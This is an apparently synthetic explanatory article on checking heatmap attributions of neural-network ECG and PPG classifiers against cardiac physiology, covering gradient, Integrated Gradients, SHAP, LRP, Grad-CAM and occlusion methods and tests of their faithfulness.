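# Checking explanations of ECG and PPG classifiers against known physiology

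## What ECG and PPG classifiers read, and what a heatmap claims

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph over time of the small voltages the beating heart produces on the skin. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of the pulse. A sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much returns or passes through, which changes as blood fills the tissue at each beat. Doctors have used the ECG for more than a century. The PPG entered wide clinical use in the 1980s with the pulse oximeter, the finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and many smartwatches now record it.

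Neural networks trained on either signal can output a diagnosis, a heart rate or a risk, but nobody can work out how they reach it by inspecting their millions of parameters. Researchers therefore often publish the output with a heatmap, which colours the signal and is meant to show which parts mattered. They can judge heatmaps of heart signals unusually well because physiologists already know a good deal about what each part of a heartbeat means.

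### One heartbeat on the ECG

A normal beat starts in the sinus node, a patch of pacemaker cells in the upper part of the heart. The impulse spreads through the atria (the two upper chambers), passes slowly through the atrioventricular node, and then runs quickly through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and body. Muscle cells discharge as the impulse reaches them (depolarisation) and recharge afterwards (repolarisation).

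Each step appears on the trace. The atria produce a small rounded bump, the P wave. The ventricles produce a sharp spike, the QRS complex, whose highest point is the R-peak. The QRS complex ends at the J point, where a nearly level stretch called the ST segment begins. The broad T wave comes last, as the ventricles recharge. The R-peak is the easiest part of the beat for software to find, so the usual measure of rhythm is the RR interval, the time from one R-peak to the next. Sixty divided by the RR interval in seconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute.

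*Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) gives the accepted adult limits for the PR interval, the QRS complex and the ST segment. *Physiological Monitoring Applications of Wearable Multimodal Fusion Systems* (Rathnayake, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds typical values for the waves. Durations are in milliseconds (ms) and heights in millivolts (mV).

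| Part of the beat | Event in the heart | Typical duration | Typical height |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Atria discharge | Under 120 ms | Under 0.25 mV |
| PR interval (start of P wave to start of QRS complex) | Impulse travels from atria to ventricles | 120 to 200 ms | Not applicable |
| QRS complex | Ventricles discharge | 60 to 100 ms, at most 120 ms | Often around 1 mV at the R-peak |
| ST segment | Ventricles fully active | About 80 ms | Close to the resting level |
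| T wave | Ventricles recharge | 100 to 250 ms | Usually well below the R-peak |

These limits are conventions, and some people without known heart disease fall outside them. Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017), in *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, measured 486,014 ECGs from Brazilian primary care, after excluding patients with major abnormalities, certain illnesses or any medication. Among men in their forties, the median QRS complex lasted 94 ms, which is inside the limit, but the upper end of the normal range for the P wave, set at the 98th percentile, was 136 ms. For the PR interval, the upper end rose from 204 ms in men in their forties to 246 ms in men in their eighties. Median heart rate varied even more with age, from 107 beats per minute in boys aged one or two to 66 in men in their forties. Anyone who checks a model against normal values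 therefore needs the values for the patient's age.

A standard ECG records each heartbeat in twelve leads. A lead is a voltage traced over time, either between two electrodes or between one electrode and an average of several. Ten electrodes provide six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6). Depolarisation moving towards a lead's positive electrode pushes the trace up, and depolarisation moving away pushes it down, so the same beat has a different shape in each lead.

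Doctors use these differences to locate damage. A blocked right coronary artery typically raises the ST segment in leads II, III and aVF, which face the underside of the heart, and often lowers it in I and aVL. An attribution for a 12-lead ECG therefore has to highlight the right leads as well as the right moments. Wearable devices commonly record only one or two leads, so attributions for their recordings mostly can't be checked by lead.

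### The PPG pulse and the intensive-care monitor

The PPG records the changes in blood volume that follow the heart's electrical events. Each pulse rises steeply to a systolic peak, when the tissue holds the most blood. It then falls to a small dip, the dicrotic notch, around the time the aortic valve closes. A lower diastolic peak often follows, 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the systolic one, as pressure waves return from more distant arteries. The time between successive pulses, called the inter-beat interval, is used in place of the RR interval.

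The shape of the PPG pulse is a less reliable reference than the shape of an ECG beat. Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) note in *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring* that the PPG has no widely accepted unit of measurement, so it has no equivalent of the ECG's millivolt limits. The pulse's shape differs between the wrist and the finger, and changes with age, exercise and how hard the sensor presses on the skin. As of 2022, the mechanisms behind this shape were not fully understood.

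Intensive-care monitors record both signals for days. The largest open collection, the *MIMIC-III Waveform Database* (Moody, Moody and colleagues, 2020), contains 67,830 sets of recordings from about 30,000 patients at one Boston hospital. Nearly all the sets include at least one ECG lead, and many add continuous arterial blood pressure, a fingertip PPG and a breathing signal. A set can have up to eight signals at once, stored at 125 samples a second. Other units store more detail, such as the children's unit in Aachen described in *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* (2026), which keeps the ECG at 500 samples a second and other waveforms at 125.

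Besides the waveforms, the monitor stores numbers such as heart rate and breathing rate, typically once a second or once a minute. Moody, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *MIMIC-IV Waveform Database*, explain that the monitor's software derives many of these numbers from the waveforms. Training a network to reproduce the monitor's heart rate therefore means training it to imitate that software, including its errors.

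The Boston recordings also have a timing defect. The ECG leads line up with one another, but any other signal can be out of line with them by up to 500 ms, and this delay may change during a recording. At 70 beats per minute, 500 ms is more than half a beat, so a heatmap that seems to link an R-peak with the pulse that follows it may be linking it with the wrong pulse.

### From samples to an output, and from an output to a heatmap

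The network receives a recording as a grid of numbers. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, used 100 samples a second from each of 12 leads and gave their networks 2.5 seconds at a time. Each input is therefore 250 time points by 12 leads, or 3,000 numbers, and covers about three beats at a resting heart rate. A typical QRS complex takes up nine or ten of the 250 time points.

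Their networks were convolutional, the most common kind in this field. Such a network slides short filters along the signal. Each filter multiplies a few neighbouring samples by learned weights and adds up the results, which gives a large value wherever the signal matches the pattern in the weights. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they detect longer and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled recordings until these numbers come close to the labels, without anyone having to define features such as the P wave.

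An attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of the input, meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. A doctor who would otherwise receive only "infarction, 0.93" might also receive 3,000 scores, which a program can draw as colour over the trace to make a heatmap. The attribution method, the rule that computes the scores, is separate from the network, and two methods can score the same recording and the same network differently. Some methods start from how steeply the output changes with each sample, while others pass the output back through the network's layers, dividing it up at each one.

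A published heatmap is a claim about how the network computed its output. Colour over the ST segment means that, by the chosen attribution rule, the output depended on that segment, which may itself be normal.

### Shape, timing and frequency

How physiology can help check that claim depends on whether the medical information lies in the shape of a single beat, the timing between beats, or the frequency at which something repeats.

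Some heart attacks change the shape of the heartbeat on an ECG. Namjouyan and colleagues consider an elevation of 0.1 mV or more at the J point abnormal in most leads. In V2 and V3, the threshold is 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men of 40 and over, and 0.25 mV for younger men. The diagnosis typically rests on new elevation in at least two neighbouring leads. If a network detects infarction of the heart's underside, a check can therefore measure how much of its attribution falls on the ST segments of leads II, III and aVF. New Q waves (the small downward start of the QRS complex) and inverted T waves can also point to infarction, so a check that accepted only the ST segment would penalize a sound model that used them.

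In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, and the heart beats at irregular intervals. On an ECG, a clinician looks for this irregular rhythm, missing P waves and fine ripples called f waves. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, point out that only the irregular rhythm is clinically interpretable on a PPG, because atrial activity barely registers in the signal.

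One timing measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between peaks divided by their mean. Intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 800 ms give about 1%, and intervals of 620, 940, 710 and 1,050 ms give about 21%. This difference lies in the distances between peaks, not in any single sample. Timing is therefore harder to check than shape, because a heatmap can only colour samples.

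Heart rate is the simplest example of a frequency feature. *Calculation of Heartbeat Rate and SpO2 Parameters Using a Smartphone Camera* (2023) describes a method that splits the brightness signal from a phone camera into its component frequencies, finds the strongest and multiplies it by 60, so a peak at 1.2 hertz (cycles per second) means 72 beats per minute. Fifteen breaths a minute is 0.25 hertz, and a network that outputs a breathing rate should respond to variation at that lower frequency.

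Charlton and colleagues advise filtering a PPG differently depending on what is being measured. A filter that removes frequencies above 2.25 hertz can leave enough signal to estimate heart rate. Measuring the intervals between beats requires frequencies up to about 5 hertz, and measuring the shape of the pulse requires frequencies up to about 20. So if a researcher removes frequencies above 5 hertz before training, the network receives little of the fine shape, and a heatmap that highlights the dicrotic notch on the unfiltered trace is suspect.

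For some classifier outputs, physiology provides no expectation to check a heatmap against. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) contrasts older ECG software, which measures preset features and applies rules to them, with networks that learn from the whole waveform. It dates the field's start to a 2019 network by Attia and colleagues that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle. In a test on more than 52,000 patients, the network detected 86.3% of cases and correctly ruled out the condition in 85.7% of the other patients. Human readers cannot detect this condition from the same tracing, so there is no agreed part of the beat that a heatmap should highlight.

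### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts consider relevant. A cardiologist can judge plausibility from the heatmap alone, but judging faithfulness also requires information about the network.

Faithfulness and plausibility both come in degrees, but it helps to treat each as present or absent. The earlier network that detects infarction of the heart's underside can illustrate the four combinations. If it relies on raised ST segments in leads II, III and aVF, and the heatmap marks them, the attribution is both faithful and plausible.

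Suppose that most of the infarction recordings in the training data came from one emergency department, whose machines leave a faint electrical hum on the trace, and that the network responds to the hum. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the condition. A heatmap that highlights the flat stretches between beats, where the hum stands out, is faithful but implausible. Such a heatmap is useful because it can expose the shortcut before the network is used on patients. However, a heatmap can also be faithful but implausible because the network has found a real sign that cardiologists do not use, so implausibility alone does not show that a model is faulty.

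An attribution can also be both unfaithful and implausible. For example, a network may correctly rely on the ST segments while the attribution method spreads colour across the whole recording. People are then likely to reject a sound model or spend a long time looking for a fault that does not exist.

An attribution that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. For example, the network can respond to the hum while the heatmap marks the ST segments. This need not be a coincidence, since a method that multiplies each score by the height of the signal will tend to colour a raised ST segment simply because it is raised. A cardiologist who recognises the textbook sign might then approve a network that may fail at a hospital whose machines do not hum.

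Wagner and colleagues warn that inaccurate explanations can mislead users about how a model works. They also note that earlier ECG studies mostly used attribution maps to argue about whether a network's criteria match expert knowledge, and rarely justified their choice of method. Such arguments rely only on whether the heatmap looks plausible. A network that uses the ST segment and one that uses the hum can produce identical heatmaps, so telling them apart requires altering the signal or the network and checking how the output changes.

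## Computing an attribution, and what each method builds in

The attribution method determines what a high score means. A score can be a slope of the output with respect to the input, a share of the output, or the drop in the output when part of the signal is removed. Two heatmaps of the same heartbeat can therefore differ without either being wrong.

In the formulas below, x is the recording, treated as a single list of voltages, and xᵢ is one sample in that list. F(x) is the output to be explained, such as a network's score for ischaemia (a shortage of blood reaching the heart muscle). Some methods also need a reference input, x′, which is a second signal to compare with the recording.

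### The slope of the output

The plain gradient, which many papers call saliency, is the slope of the output with respect to each sample:

scoreᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient at each sample measures how fast the output would rise if the voltage there rose slightly. Software computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculus as training. They are in units of output per millivolt, so a wave's height does not itself increase its attribution.

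The gradient can miss a feature that strongly affected the output if small changes to that feature no longer make a difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives x no importance, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if the ST segment in an ECG is already so high that another 0.1 mV doesn't change the network's output, the segment may stay uncoloured even though it determined the diagnosis.

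Slopes also tend to jump about between neighbouring samples. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to N copies of the recording and averaging their gradients:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂F/∂xᵢ, with each slope taken at x + noiseₙ

The attribution now reflects the average slope among signals similar to this one, and the noise determines how similar they are. SignXAI's *Explanation Methods List*, the documentation of an open-source attribution package, gives defaults of 50 copies and a noise scale of 0.2. If a program adds that noise unscaled to a recording in millivolts, the noise scale is 0.2 mV, twice the 0.1 mV ST elevation that counts as abnormal in most leads.

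### From slopes to contributions

Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the voltage at that sample:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a network that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, gradient times input is exactly what each sample adds to the output compared with a voltage of zero. Real networks are nonlinear, but the method extends the slope at the recording in a straight line back to zero, so it still assigns zero attribution to a feature if the output is flat around the feature's recorded value.

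Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows the curve instead. It starts at the reference input, moves to the recording along a straight path, and averages the slope along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the recording. Each sample's score is the part of the difference in output between the two signals that the method attributes to that sample. In the flat-topped example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output.

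The scores always add up to that difference, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

A small step dα along the path moves each sample by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the output changes by the sum of each sample's slope times its movement. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the total change in output. Grouping the same terms by sample gives the scores, so the scores add up to that total. For example, if a network outputs 0.93 for the recording and 0.03 for the reference input, the scores add up to 0.90.

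Completeness fixes only the total. A rule that gave the entire 0.90 to the first sample of the recording would also satisfy completeness, so satisfying it doesn't show that the division among samples is sensible. The check is very useful for catching numerical errors, because a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding steps when the error is larger.

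*CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a large ECG network trained with the help of written reports, used 128 points, accepted an error of up to 15%, and excluded examples above that limit. It also considered only correctly detected cases, starting with those the network rated most probable. The 149 maps reviewed therefore come from confident, correct predictions whose attributions met the error limit, and are not a fair sample of how the network behaves.

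### Choosing the reference input

Most software uses a flat line at zero as the reference input unless the user supplies something else. SignXAI does so, and CardioLoom also used a flat line. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the network's output for a reference input should be near zero, and that the input should contain no signal, as a black image contains no objects. An ECG network's output for a flat line is easy to check, and worth checking because the training data may contain no such recording.

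Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, object to using a flat line as the reference input because it corresponds to no meaningful state of the heart. (A stopped heart leaves a nearly flat trace, but cardiologists don't diagnose ischaemia by comparing an ECG with it.) Cardiologists look for departures from a normal or resting ECG, so the researchers used one as the reference. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, trained a network to recognise the activity, and explained its outputs by comparison with the same kind of recording made while sitting.

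The two recordings must be aligned before subtraction, because an R-peak in one that coincides with a T wave in the other produces large differences unrelated to exercise. Getnet and colleagues therefore slid the resting ECG through one full heartbeat and kept the position where it best matched the other recording. But a single shift cannot correct for a difference in heart rate. R-peaks are 1,000 ms apart at 60 beats per minute and 500 ms apart at 120, so if one pair of peaks is aligned, the next peaks in the two recordings are 500 ms apart. Comparing one beat at a time avoids most of this problem.

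With the resting reference, QRS complexes scored low for almost every activity, while the regions around the P and T waves scored high. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the QRS complex least. But the formula would produce low scores there however heavily the network relied on the QRS complex, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and therefore the score, is close to zero where the two recordings nearly coincide.

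Preprocessing can change what a flat line represents. Getnet and colleagues scaled their voltages to run from 0 to 1 before giving them to the network, so a flat line at zero represents the bottom of the voltage range rather than the heart's resting level.

Other reference inputs suit other questions. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from EEGs, used both a flat line and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, to see how much the maps depended on the choice. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) points out that no patient is without information, and uses the average patient as the reference for its prostate cancer data. An average ECG works as a reference only if the beats are aligned first, because averaging unaligned recordings cancels most of the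 waves and leaves a nearly flat line.

The reference input can also be built from the recording itself. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) extend Integrated Gradients to frequencies and suggest using the recording with one component filtered out. If that component is electrical hum, the scores divide up only the change in output that the hum causes.

### Shapley values and their shortcuts

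Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For a network, imagine replacing the whole recording with the reference input and then restoring the samples one at a time. Each restored sample changes the output by some amount, which depends on the samples already in place. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

scoreᵢ = average over all orders of [F(earlier samples and i restored) − F(earlier samples restored)]

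These scores also add up to F(x) − F(x′), but they can differ from the Integrated Gradients scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference value is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output rises only once both inputs have been restored, and each input is restored last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

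A recording of 3,000 numbers has too many orders to try them all, so SHAP methods approximate the average. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) compares four of them on a network that classifies single beats. Permutation SHAP tries a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs for many mixtures of the recording and the reference input. GradientSHAP averages slopes at points between the recording and several reference inputs, much like Integrated Gradients with more than one reference. DeepSHAP similarly extends DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for the reference input, to several references.

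Maps from the permutation and kernel versions jumped abruptly from sample to sample, and Beck and John preferred the smoother maps from the other two. Smoother maps are easier to look at but not necessarily more accurate. The permutation and kernel versions can also give the network a signal with half its samples from a heartbeat and half from a flat line. Such a signal resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's response to it may reveal little about real ECGs.

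DeepLIFT is a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It replaces the slope at each unit with the unit's average slope between the reference input and the recording. This approximation works reasonably well for ordinary convolutional networks, but the paper found that it gave meaningless results for recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

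### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. In the version called LRP-ε, a unit j with activity aⱼ, connected to units k in the next layer by weights wⱼₖ, receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε × sign(zₖ))] × Rₖ

where zₖ is the total input to unit k and Rₖ is the share that unit k has received. The question is how much of the output reaches each sample if every unit divides its share in proportion to what it was given. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. As *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains, it also absorbs some of the output where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict one another, so the scores may add up to less than the output.

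LRP-ε gives the same scores as Gradient × Input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, if ε is negligible. An active ReLU passes its whole input forward, so LRP's proportional share equals the gradient times the input. According to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), LRP behaves erratically with units that have a nonzero output when their input is zero. The equality can also fail when ε is large. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, set ε to half the standard deviation of the input, and readers cannot tell whether a paper that reports only "LRP" used a similar setting.

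### Why Grad-CAM is coarse on a heartbeat

Grad-CAM does not score the samples at all. It scores positions in the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel c responds to a learned pattern and A꜀(t) is the strength of that response at position t:

weight꜀ = average over t of ∂F/∂A꜀(t)

score(t) = ReLU(Σ꜀ weight꜀ × A꜀(t))

The method shows where in the recording the network detects patterns that raise the output. The ReLU sets the score to zero at any position whose patterns lower the output. The method then stretches the few resulting scores to the length of the recording.

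A Grad-CAM map is coarse because convolutional networks shorten the signal as they process it. Beck and John's network takes single beats of 0.6 seconds, or 216 samples, and its last convolutional layer has only 33 positions. They did not apply Grad-CAM to it, but the map's resolution would follow from the layer sizes. The filters span 50, 10 and 5 positions, and the network halves the signal's length after each of the first two. Each of the 33 positions therefore draws on 87 of the original samples, or about 240 ms. That is long enough to include the QRS complex, the ST segment and part of the T wave, and stretching the map to the length of the beat cannot recover which of them mattered.

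Stretching the map can also move the colour. The filters in this network do not run past the ends of the signal, so the first of the 33 positions is centred on the 44th sample, but stretching the map places it at the start of the signal. The R-peak lies 200 ms into each segment, and a score centred on it would appear about 60 ms too early, roughly where the QRS complex has yet to begin. Networks that pad the ends of the signal largely avoid this shift but are often deeper. The network in *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) halves the time resolution every two layers. After five halvings of a signal with 500 samples a second, neighbouring positions are 64 ms apart.

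Grad-CAM's coarse grid can locate a dog in a photograph, but it can blur together the parts of a heartbeat, which are short, close together and different in meaning. Most one-dimensional ECG networks also combine all the leads in their first layer, so Grad-CAM gives only one score for each moment and can't show which lead the score came from.

### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no slopes. A program replaces a stretch S of the recording, runs the network again and subtracts:

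score of S = F(x) − F(x with S replaced)

Occlusion measures how far the classifier's output falls when a stretch of the signal is replaced. The result depends on the length of the stretch and on what replaces it. For example, a flat line in the middle of a T wave creates a sudden step at each end, and the network may respond to those steps.

Another problem is that an ECG usually contains several beats with the same abnormality. Suppose a network responds to the highest ST segment in a recording, and three beats have equally raised ST segments. Hiding any one of these segments doesn't change the output, so each scores zero, although together they determine the output. Replacing the ST segments of all the beats at once would reveal their combined effect.

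### Why tall waves collect high scores

The formulas show where a dependence on height comes from. Write gᵢ for the slope at sample i, averaged along the path in the case of Integrated Gradients. With a flat reference input at zero, x′ᵢ = 0, so

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − 0) × gᵢ = xᵢgᵢ

Subtracting zero leaves the voltage as a factor, just as in Gradient × Input. If the network is equally sensitive to an R-peak of 1.5 mV and an ST segment raised by 0.1 mV, the R-peak scores 15 times as high. LRP-ε has the same factor because of its link with Gradient × Input, and DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP have it because they subtract a reference input.

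Wave height has a large effect on the scores from these methods in practice. Gumpfer and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.69 between the size of the voltage and the size of the Integrated Gradients score across four diagnoses. However, if a wave doesn't affect the network's output, the slope of the output with respect to that wave is zero, so the wave scores zero however tall it is.

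If the reference input has waves of its own, the attribution depends on how much the patient's signal differs from the reference, rather than on the height of the patient's waves. An R-peak that is the same in both scores zero, regardless of its height. The scores therefore depend on which reference is chosen.

The SIGN variants, which Gumpfer and others proposed in 2023, keep the direction of the voltage and discard its size:

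scoreᵢ = sign(xᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the slope by the sign of the voltage gives the slope with respect to the size of the deflection. It shows whether the output would rise if the wave grew in the direction it already points, up or down. LRP-SIGN applies the ordinary LRP rules down to the first layer, then uses the sign in place of the voltage. SmoothGrad × SIGN multiplies the averaged slopes by the sign.

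These variants have their own weakness near zero, where the PR and ST segments usually lie. A sample at 0.01 mV and one at −0.01 mV get opposite signs, so a little noise or a slightly different drift correction can reverse the score. SignXAI has a threshold, mu, that sets where the sign changes, and its default is zero. SIGN scores also no longer add up to a difference in output, so their total can't be checked against it.

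### One ischaemia score, three correct answers

A score simple enough to calculate by hand shows how much depends on the question. Let

f = 6s + 0.6r

where s is the level of the ST segment and r the height of the R-peak, both in millivolts. The patient has s = 0.1 and r = 1.5, so f = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Nothing about this model is hidden.

| Method | ST segment | R-peak | ST segment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
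| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Gradient × SIGN | 6 | 0.6 | 91% |
| Gradient × Input, or Integrated Gradients from a flat line | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Integrated Gradients from a normal beat (s = 0, r = 1.5) | 0.6 | 0 | 100% |

The gradient's 91% is right for comparing how sensitive the score is to each voltage. Raising the ST segment by 0.1 mV adds 0.6 to the score, while raising the R-peak by the same amount adds only 0.06. The 40% is right for breaking down the total score of 1.5, since the R-peak supplies 0.9 of it. The normal beat already scores 0.9, so the patient's raised ST segment accounts for the whole difference between the two beats. Doctors usually want to know why a patient scores higher than a healthy person, and this last comparison comes closest to answering that.

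Each of the three methods builds in an assumption. The gradient treats a millivolt of ST elevation and a millivolt of R-peak as equal changes, although R-peaks vary far more between people. An attribution measured against "a normal beat" depends on which normal beat is chosen. A beat from a healthy person with an R-peak of 1.0 mV would score 0.6, leaving a difference of 0.9 to explain. The ST segment would then get 0.6 of that 0.9, or 67%, and the R-peak would get the remaining 0.3.

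A heatmap that follows the height of the signal can therefore be faithful. The flat-line map describes f correctly, but its 60% on the R-peak is not evidence that the model detects ischaemia mainly from the R-peak. Gumpfer and colleagues argue that when methods disagree about the same network and recordings, they cannot all be tracking the network equally well. The ischaemia score is a counterexample, because its gradient and its flat-line map disagree by 51 percentage points, yet both follow exactly from the model. In a real network, some of the disagreement may come from errors such as too few integration steps or a large ε, but disagreement alone does not show which map is wrong.

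### What to write down before computing anything

Analysts should choose the method, the reference input and the settings before they see any maps. Otherwise, they can keep changing these choices until a map looks medically convincing. Depending on the method, the settings may include the number of steps, the amount of noise, the value of ε, the layer that Grad-CAM uses or the length of the hidden stretch of signal.

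An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Networks usually compute a raw score z, the logit, and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so gradients of the probability are weakest where the prediction is most certain. *CardioLoom* avoids this by explaining the logit for having the condition minus the logit for not having it. SignXAI explains the highest output by default, which may not be the diagnosis under discussion if the network has many diagnoses.

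Sign handling matters most when the abnormality is a downward shift in the signal. Suppose that a different score, f = −6s + 0.6r, detects a lowered ST segment, and the patient has s = −0.1 and r = 1.5. The gradient is −6 for the ST segment and 0.6 for the R-peak. A map of absolute values gives the ST segment 91% of the attribution, while a map that keeps only positive scores gives it none. Gradient × SIGN turns the −6 into +6, so the ST segment gets 91% in both maps. Gumpfer and colleagues keep only positive scores when they compare maps with clinical guidelines, which may put the plain gradient at a disadvantage for patients with a lowered ST segment.

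Smoothing an attribution map can spread high scores from one part of the beat into the next. Before measuring how similar their maps were, Arends and colleagues smoothed them with a filter 31 samples wide, which covers 62 ms at 500 samples a second. That is enough to spread a high score at the end of the QRS complex into the ST segment.

Normalisation, the rescaling of scores for display, can change their meaning. The tutorial SignXAI2's *ECG Time Series* rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes −1 and its highest 1. Scores of −2, 0 and 6 become −1, −0.5 and 1, so a sample with no influence appears in the colour used for evidence against the diagnosis. The example code in SIGN-XAI-2's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* instead divides by the largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero.

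Cut-offs can erase broad features whose samples each score low. Gumpfer and colleagues scale the positive scores of each map to run from 0 to 1 and delete everything below 0.05. If each of the 40 samples in an ST segment scores 0.04, the segment totals 1.6, more than a single R-peak sample with the maximum score of 1, but the cut-off would remove the whole segment. Scaling each map by its own maximum also makes a recording that barely affected the output look as colourful as one that affected it strongly, so the raw maximum should be reported with the map.

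## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Researchers use four common tests to check whether a heatmap describes the network, which comparing heatmaps by eye cannot show. In each test, they change one thing, such as the weights or the highly scored samples, and measure what happens.

| Test | What the analyst changes | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | The attribution method | Methods with different formulas mark the same samples | Maps differ in ways the formulas do not explain |
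| Retraining | The random weights from which training starts | Equally accurate networks get similar maps | Each network gets a different map |
| Randomisation | The learned weights | The map loses its resemblance to the original | The map survives |
| Perturbation | The samples with the highest scores | The output or accuracy falls faster than after random changes | It falls no faster |

Arends and colleagues ran all four on ECG networks. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, recorded in Utrecht between 1997 and 2020. They reduced each 10-second recording to a median beat, which removes the variation between successive beats and, with it, most of the information about rhythm. They trained a separate network ten times for each of nine diagnoses: normal, slow and fast sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block (a long PR interval), left and right bundle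 branch block (delayed conduction to one ventricle), low QRS voltage, and thickening of the left ventricle. Applying 12 attribution methods to the resulting 90 networks produced more than 1.5 million maps.

The Utrecht networks' accuracy, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), averaged above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher output to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with atrial fibrillation get outputs of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it get 0.6 and 0.1. The patient with the condition has the higher output in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

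### Agreement between methods

The analyst keeps the network and the recording fixed, computes an attribution map with each method, and correlates the maps sample by sample. A correlation of 1 means two maps rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

In the Utrecht results, attribution methods mostly agreed when their formulas were similar. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad correlated at 0.96 with GradientSHAP, but the two formulas are closely related, so one map adds little confirmation of the other. Correlations between methods from different families were all low. Gradient × Input was an exception to the pattern, because it is the plain gradient multiplied by the voltage but did not correlate with the plain gradient.

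Arends and colleagues treat these numbers as describing the methods, not as measuring faithfulness. Agreement would be stronger evidence of faithfulness between methods that work differently, such as occlusion and Integrated Gradients.

### Retraining from another random start

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks even when both are equally accurate. The retraining test computes an attribution map of the same ECG for each network and correlates the maps.

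For most methods, the average correlation in Utrecht was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad had the highest average, 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.29. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Even for normal sinus rhythm, where Arends and colleagues expected only a few segments to matter, the average over all methods was 0.57.

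Arends and colleagues cite the principle that networks should receive the same attributions if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input. Networks with similar accuracy may not meet this condition. They also acknowledge that training from different starting points can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. For example, one network might detect left bundle branch block from the width of the QRS complex in V1 and another from its shape in V6, and faithful maps of the two should differ.

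This objection does not explain the gap between SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM, because both were applied to the same 90 networks. It does mean that a low correlation alone does not show that a method misrepresents the network. A high correlation is not enough to show that a method reflects the network either, because a rule that always coloured the R-peak, regardless of the network, would score 1.

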